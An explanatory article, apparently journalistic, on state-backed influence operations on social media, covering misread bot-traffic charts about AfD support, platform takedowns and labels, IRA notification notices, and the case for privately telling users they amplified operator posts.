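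The chart people cited most came from Cloudflare, a company that handles web traffic. It showed automated traffic from Yandex's network falling to 0.4 percent of its recent peak. Most of this traffic comes from Yandex's search crawler, a program that indexes web pages and stops when Yandex goes offline. The chart does not count social media accounts. One version, with 674,000 views, added the Reform UK logo and a claim that the party's traffic had collapsed, although the chart contained no data about the party.

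Tomáš Zdechovský, a Czech member of the European Parliament, shared another chart, which appeared to show activity around the AfD falling by 30 percent and then by 56 percent. It named no source or platform. He added that the drop would be telling if confirmed, but the next day the French newspaper *Le Parisien* ran the claim under a headline about a collapse in pro-Trump and pro-AfD activity.

Graphika compared the claims with its own data. Accounts in AfD-related communities published 40,365 posts on Sunday 11 October, down 4 percent from 42,040 a week earlier. The number of accounts posting fell from 1,037 to 1,022. Over the previous 11 weeks, the Sunday post total had risen or fallen by as much as 38 percent from one week to the next. None of the political communities in the claims lost its active accounts or heaviest posters. The clearest declines were among Russian speakers.

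The figures show that a large part of the AfD's online support did not vanish with Yandex. Some of the accounts could still be fake, since an operator in St Petersburg could use another company's servers, and a few missing accounts would not change the total much. But people who already believed that AfD supporters were Russian bots accepted a chart of search-engine traffic as proof.

### What platforms do about amplifiers

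Platforms' rules are more precise than most of these accusations. Facebook's rule on coordinated inauthentic behaviour targets deception about identity, not opinions that help a foreign government. Someone who opposes a data centre under their own name therefore does not break it, even if they share a cartoon that a Chinese operator made. In its August announcement, X similarly referred to its Authenticity policy and called the debate itself legitimate.

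The rule is harder to apply to groups like PJNET, whose members were real people tweeting prepared messages. Removing operators can also affect people who have broken no rule, in more ways than deleting their retweets.

In July 2018, Facebook found that operators had used a fake page called "Resisters" to create an event for a protest against a white nationalist rally in Washington. Five genuine pages had joined as hosts and were helping people get there. Facebook disabled the event, contacted the administrators of the genuine pages, and said that it would inform the roughly 2,600 users who had expressed interest and the more than 600 who planned to attend. The local activists, who would have protested without the fake page, objected that the protest was real and that Facebook had made it look like a foreign plot.

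Platforms have also told users about past contact with the IRA. Twitter began sending notices in January 2018 and soon raised the total to about 1.4 million. The notices went to people who had followed an IRA account or had retweeted, quoted, liked, mentioned or replied to one during the election period, so even an angry reply to @TEN_GOP could prompt a notice. People who had only seen the posts, probably a much larger group, were not notified.

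From December 2017, Facebook offered a page where users could check whether they had liked or followed the IRA's pages or Instagram accounts. Users had to find the page themselves, and it did not cover people who had seen the posts because a friend shared them. Neither company appears to have published a test of whether its notices made people more careful about sharing or less willing to talk about politics.

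Labels on state media work differently, because they identify a source before people share its posts. In an experiment, Nassetta and Gross (2020) found that a label could reduce the effect of misleading RT material on people's beliefs, but only if it was prominent enough for them to notice. Liang, Zhu and Li (2022) found that people shared fewer tweets from Chinese media accounts after Twitter labelled the accounts in August 2020, and that the fall was larger for political news. But Twitter also stopped recommending the labelled accounts then, so part of the fall may be because fewer people saw the tweets.

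Such labels cannot help with a persona like Jenna Abrams, because a platform can label an account only if it knows who is behind it. They can also discredit a source unfairly. In April 2023, Twitter labelled the American broadcaster NPR as state-affiliated, although NPR was editorially independent and received only a small part of its budget from the government. NPR stopped using Twitter, and Twitter removed its state-media labels later that month.

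Platforms still remove accounts in 2026, but they share less of the evidence. Twitter once gave researchers the removed posts, and the Stanford Internet Observatory, where DiResta worked, published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and coordinated operations between 2019 and 2024. In August 2026, X announced what DiResta describes as its first public takedown in years. X published totals and a few screenshots but did not name the accounts or their operators, so users cannot use the announcement to check whether they shared one of the posts. Linvill could test the claim only because Clemson had kept data from the suspended accounts.

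### Whether to tell people

The best argument for telling amplifiers who was behind the posts they shared is that many of them would want to know. An American who shared @Crystal1Johnson's posts against racism might agree with every word and still not want to help the IRA build its audience. Others would not care who wrote the posts. Only the people who shared them can decide whether the source matters, and they cannot decide if the platform does not tell them what it was.

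The main risk is that people will take a notice as an accusation. J. M. Berger, who helped develop the methods behind Hamilton 68, wrote when it launched that some people share Russia's views but reached them independently. They might read a warning about Russian influence as a claim that their opinions are not their own, and some would probably post less afterwards. Richards points out that once people connect a protest with a foreign government, they find the protest easier to dismiss.

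It is unclear how often this silences people. Monsour's memory of the hidden books shows why someone might become more cautious, but not that she stopped posting. In Utah, Alliance for a Better Utah responded to O'Leary's accusations with a fundraising video showing a hammer and sickle, and sued on behalf of five residents who said officials had not properly consulted them. O'Leary agreed to shrink the project to a quarter of its original size after the president of the state senate raised concerns. But the alliance's activists were organised and had lawyers, and a person with 200 followers might react differently to the same accusation.

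A private notice is much less likely to cause stigma than a public list. In it, the platform could identify the post, tell the person whether they had shared it or only replied, and make clear that they had broken no rule. The platform should send the notice only when it is confident about the operator. If it mistook a sincere activist for an agent, it would send a false warning about that activist to everyone who had shared their posts. A detector's score is not enough, because when operators are rare, most of the accounts it flags may be innocent.

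Platforms could also test how notices affect users. A company could first send notices to a randomly chosen half of the affected users, then compare how often the two halves shared unfamiliar sources and how much they posted about politics over the next few weeks. The results would show whether the notices had made people more careful or just made them post less.

Boosted accounts need a warning too, and may need it more urgently. X's August disclosure identified an article from the *Southern Maryland Chronicle*, a local news site, as material the fake accounts had promoted. The site's publisher, David Higgins II, then had to tell the Free Beacon that the site had not paid for the promotion, had no relationship with the accounts and did not know who ran them.
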